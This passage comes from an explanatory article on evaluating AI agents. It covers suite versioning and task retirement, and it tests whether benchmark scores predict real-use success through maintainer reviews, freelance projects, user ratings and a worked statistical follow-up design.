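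A new version of a suite can change scores a great deal. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter standards than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, and SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, dropping from third place to last among the six models compared. None of the models had become worse, and because Cognition ran them on both versions, readers can separate the effect of the new tasks from differences between models. The invented evaluator could likewise run two or three agents on both versions whenever the suite changes.

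Frequent small repairs would make scores hard to compare, so it's better to release them together, the approach chosen for *MLE-Bench*. Until then, the evaluator can list the faults and publish a score that excludes the affected tasks.

### Retiring tasks

If a website has changed and nobody saved a copy, or if experts still disagree about what the instruction means after it has been rewritten, the task can't be repaired and the evaluator should retire it. Tasks that depend on live services need regular checks even if nobody has edited them. Running the reference solutions every month would have revealed most of the broken Chrome tasks in OSWorld fairly quickly.

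A sound task can also become too easy to be informative. Anthropic moves tasks that agents almost always pass into a *regression suite*, which developers run after each change to check that nothing has broken. Moving these tasks lowers scores on the main suite even if the agents haven't changed. If an agent passes 150 of 200 tasks and the evaluator moves 40 that every agent passes, the agent's score drops from 75% to 69% (110 of 160). This is another reason to give the shortened suite a new version number.

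Replacing a whole benchmark has larger effects. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the company's coding index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The new ranking may well be better, since DeepSWE removed a known way to copy answers, but *Veritas* found 36 DeepSWE tasks that gave full marks to incomplete solutions. A replacement needs its own audit before anyone relies on it. Reviewing a random sample of 100 tasks, as the LessWrong author did for SWE-Bench Pro, is a low-effort way to start.

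## Testing whether suite scores predict success in real use

A suite can pass its audit and still predict poorly which agent would serve people better. To test its predictions, the evaluator has to give several agents open-ended requests and check whether those with higher suite scores do better. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call this relationship *predictive validity* and measure it by the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on other work.

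### Ways of returning to real use

| Design | Who decides | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert review of complete work | Specialists who don't know what produced it | Faults that no grader in the suite looks for | Whether the person who asked would care about them |
| Acceptance by the person who would use the work | The user | Whether the work is good enough for its purpose | Errors that the user doesn't notice |
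| Randomised comparison in a live product | Users with their own requests | Which agent does better with the real mix of work | Why it does better, and what silent users think |
| User study with follow-up turns | Recruited participants | Whether an agent can recover from a poor first attempt | How people behave when the work is their own |

Some studies combine clients' acceptance of real work with grading criteria written by experts. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a study by the freelancing platform Upwork that used 322 jobs clients had already accepted from freelancers and paid for. Other expert freelancers wrote between five and 20 acceptance criteria for each job. The clients' acceptance shows that people could do the work, but the criteria are still the freelancers' idea of what a client would want.

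### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR (2026) compared the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, and decided whether they would merge each patch into the project. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a score of 100% means that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones.

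On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

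The 68% comes from so few patches that its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, but anything from about 42% to 62% would be plausible. An error in the 68% would shift every model's adjusted score in the same direction, so it matters less for comparing models.

Small differences in test scores poorly predicted which patches maintainers would merge. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose. On many of the issues it gained, the patch now worked but was badly written.

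The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after getting comments. The maintainers also had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and better prompting or a round of feedback might have made many of the rejected ones acceptable.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients once paid for, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the project counts as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus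 4.8 automated 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 automated 6.3%.

Opus 4.8 scored higher than Fable 5 on the public GDPval tasks but succeeded less often on the freelance projects. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with work by experts, lists GDPval scores of 84.5% for Opus 4.8 and 78.6% for Fable 5. On the freelance projects, Fable 5 succeeded about 38 times and Opus 4.8 about 20 times, a gap of roughly two and a half standard errors. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The larger budget was meant to offset Fable 5's higher prices, but it may have given Fable 5 some advantage. The projects also involve much more visual design than ordinary office work does.

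### Epoch AI's own work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. When their work was graded by hand against the standard for employees, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index did not predict this 17-point difference. No model fully met the standard on any task.

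An earlier round of the same kind of test, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt, no human help and about as much context as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric's items. Someone would still have had to revise or reject every result, so the 65% isn't the share of the work that was done.

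With so few tasks, one or two can change the average a lot. If the November round was about the same size, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the 17-point gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The models would then probably differ, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the results. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain. This makes the failure of all six less surprising, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two models.

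### A randomised comparison with 15,000 users

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the website of OpenHands, a coding agent. The data cover more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, with a median of 10 user messages per session. The site randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent and asked the user for a rating out of five stars whenever the agent stopped work.

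Users rated the agent about 8% lower when it ran GPT-5 than when it ran Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 had scored higher on benchmarks for six of seven similar kinds of work. The results differed most for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9% in users' ratings. For fixing failures in automated builds and tests, however, GPT-5 led by more than 20% both on the benchmark and in users' ratings.

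Chen and colleagues also correlated the benchmark differences with the rating differences across the seven kinds of work. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, they report a correlation of 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but the differences in that table give about +0.30. With only seven data points, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. GPT-5's lower overall rating is much better evidence that benchmarks can mislead than the reported negative correlation is.

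Users also sent 32% fewer messages in conversations with GPT-5, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people gave up. They saved code to their projects 16% less often too, which probably would not have happened if the conversations were shorter because GPT-5 finished sooner.

Users rated only 1,747 sessions, about 5%, and these tended to contain more user messages than the rest. To use the unrated sessions, Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict ratings and applied prediction-powered inference, which narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. That method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, so the difference in message counts warrants some caution. Replacing the users with a model judge would have been worse, since ratings from three language models that read the full transcripts correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.14 to 0.23.

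Satisfaction isn't the same as success, either. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people rate their satisfaction with 150 customer-service transcripts from τ²-bench, where the company's database shows whether the agent succeeded. Higher satisfaction ratings didn't go with higher rates of success. But the raters were reading about somebody else's order, and a customer waiting for a refund would be more likely to notice that it never arrived.

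Average ratings can also hide differences between users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) built separate rankings of chat models for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena. Their correlation with the overall ranking averaged 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. People surely want different things, but one person's votes are a small sample, and the large gap between methods suggests that many of the individual rankings were unstable.

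### Finding the cause of a gap

If an agent does worse with users than its suite score predicted, the evaluator needs to know why before changing anything. The tests may be faulty, but a sound suite can also produce a misleading score.

The suite may leave out qualities that matter to users, as SWE-bench Verified leaves out code quality. In a design example from Hong and colleagues, Fable 5.1 made a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. METR asked its maintainers to record the main reason for every rejection. An evaluator who does the same can check whether the suite's rubrics cover those reasons and add any that are missing.

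The suite may also merge the user's instructions into one prompt, so it doesn't test how an agent responds to corrections. Recording whether the user would accept the first result and whether they would accept the last shows how much the corrections helped, without a second study.

A suite score may fail to predict success in real use because the mix of requests is different. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. One model can therefore lead on a particular company's work even when the two nearly tie overall. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which covers 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and trading, so Epoch's result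 may not hold for every workplace. To test whether the mix is the cause, the evaluator can weight the suite's domain scores by the new mix of requests. If the gap between the suite score and real-use success disappears, the mix was probably the cause.

Developers may have tuned their agents to the suite or to tasks like it. Mercor's figures for GDPval and for its own extension of the benchmark fit this explanation:

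| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 moves from last place on the public tasks to first on the new ones, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they less easily explain why Fable 5 lost about half as much as the others. Still, the other four models were within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so their order there meant little. Fable 5 may also be better at whatever the new tasks emphasise. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that new tasks are needed.

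Finally, the follow-up may apply a stricter standard than the suite. A report that meets every item in a suite's rubric can still lose to a professional's report in a direct comparison. The best precaution is to include some human work and grade it the same way. METR did this with human patches, and their results account for almost 11 of the 35 points in its unadjusted gap. Without them, METR would have attributed those points to the models.

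### Wrong scores that still rank agents

A suite that overstates every agent's success by 20 points would still put the agents in the right order. METR explicitly accepts the use of benchmarks to compare models, and many buyers and developers need only a comparison.

The Remote Labor Index provides some support for this defence. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge's scores are therefore useless as estimates of how much work agents can do. But its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, mostly because it placed these two well above the older models. The correlation tells us much less about how well the judge ranks close competitors such as GPT-5.5 and Opus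 4.8, which differed by only about five projects in the human grading.

Patel and colleagues report mixed results from a competition with 149 teams. Among 20 teams that entered the planning track, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69, although hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. Among 13 teams on the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the two rankings were related. The hidden tasks were still benchmark tasks, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't have shown that the rankings held for users.

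Patel and colleagues suggest treating correlations below 0.85 as a sign of unstable rankings. But a few very weak agents can raise the correlation, as they did in *K-Bench*, so comparing pairs of agents is more informative. If agents more than ten points apart on the suite almost always rank in the same order with users, but closer pairs often don't, the evaluator can trust leads of more than about ten points.

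Suite scores can track progress only if their error stays fairly constant over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier METR study, found that AI agents performed much worse on messy tasks, but it found little evidence that they improved more slowly on its more realistic ones. In the merge study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). When only models that led the field at their release were included, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Neither study rules out that the error grows over time.

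The case for using a suite to catch regressions is stronger. The evaluator compares two versions of one agent in the same harness, so most of the suite's errors should affect both versions equally. The evaluator can test whether the suite catches regressions by damaging the agent on purpose. *GAUGE* includes deliberately degraded agents and treats any measure that fails to rank them last as invalid. In the invented suite, the evaluator could remove the assistant's ability to read its calendar or make it forget earlier messages, then check that the score falls. Forgetting earlier messages probably wouldn't lower the score if every task used a single merged instruction.

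Small regressions are harder to detect. With 200 tasks and one trial each, the difference between two versions could easily have a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of less than about 8 points might be chance. The evaluator can run more trials. Another option is to compare past releases that led to complaints with those that didn't, and see how many of the bad ones the suite would have caught.

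### A follow-up for the office suite

The invented company must choose between agents A and B from the earlier example. When scores are weighted by use, A leads B by 60.0% to 57.5%. Confirming such a small lead would take about 6,100 requests per agent, so the evaluator tests the large differences that the suite predicts within domains.

The evaluator recruits 80 office workers who weren't among the original testers and collects ten real requests from each. A program assigns each request to A or B at random within each person and domain, and hides which agent is working. People can send as many follow-up messages as they like. At the end, they say whether they would use the result, either as it is or after small corrections. An abandoned request counts as a no.

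To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

requests, where a and b are the two success rates. If the mix of requests is the same as before, each agent will receive 400 requests:

| Domain | Suite score, A | Suite score, B | Requests per agent | Requests needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
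| Spreadsheet analysis | 70% | 50% | 160 | 91 |
| Document drafting | 60% | 55% | 120 | 1,531 |
| Web research | 50% | 65% | 80 | 167 |
| Changes to files and calendars | 40% | 80% | 40 | 20 |

Only the spreadsheet domain and the file and calendar domain will have enough requests, so the decision rule uses those two. The evaluator writes it down before the study begins:

- If A leads on spreadsheets and B leads on files and calendars, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, the company can rely on gaps of this size in those domains.
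- If either lead goes clearly the other way, the company stops using that domain's score to choose agents until someone has read the transcripts and found the cause.
- Any other result is inconclusive. The evaluator may recruit one more group of 80, but must then apply a stricter threshold, because a second look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result.

If the real differences are as large as the suite predicts, the first group has about a 94% chance of confirming both. If they are half as large, the chance is about 20%, so an unclear result shouldn't count against the suite.

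Users may accept a spreadsheet with a wrong total, so two analysts also check 50 accepted results from each agent for serious errors, without knowing which agent produced them. If both analysts check every result and spend 15 minutes on each, this takes 50 hours of work in total. If they find errors in five of A's results and 15 of B's, the company should be wary of choosing B even if users liked both agents equally.

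The study also tests the suite's absolute scores. Suppose people accept 45% of A's results overall, compared with the suite's 60%. The 45% has a standard error of about 3.7 points after allowing for the similarity of requests from the same person. The suite score has about the same standard error, so the 15-point gap is nearly three times its own standard error. In that case, the company should stop telling customers that A succeeds 60% of the time. If the leads within the two domains held up, it could still use the suite to compare A with B on spreadsheets and calendars.
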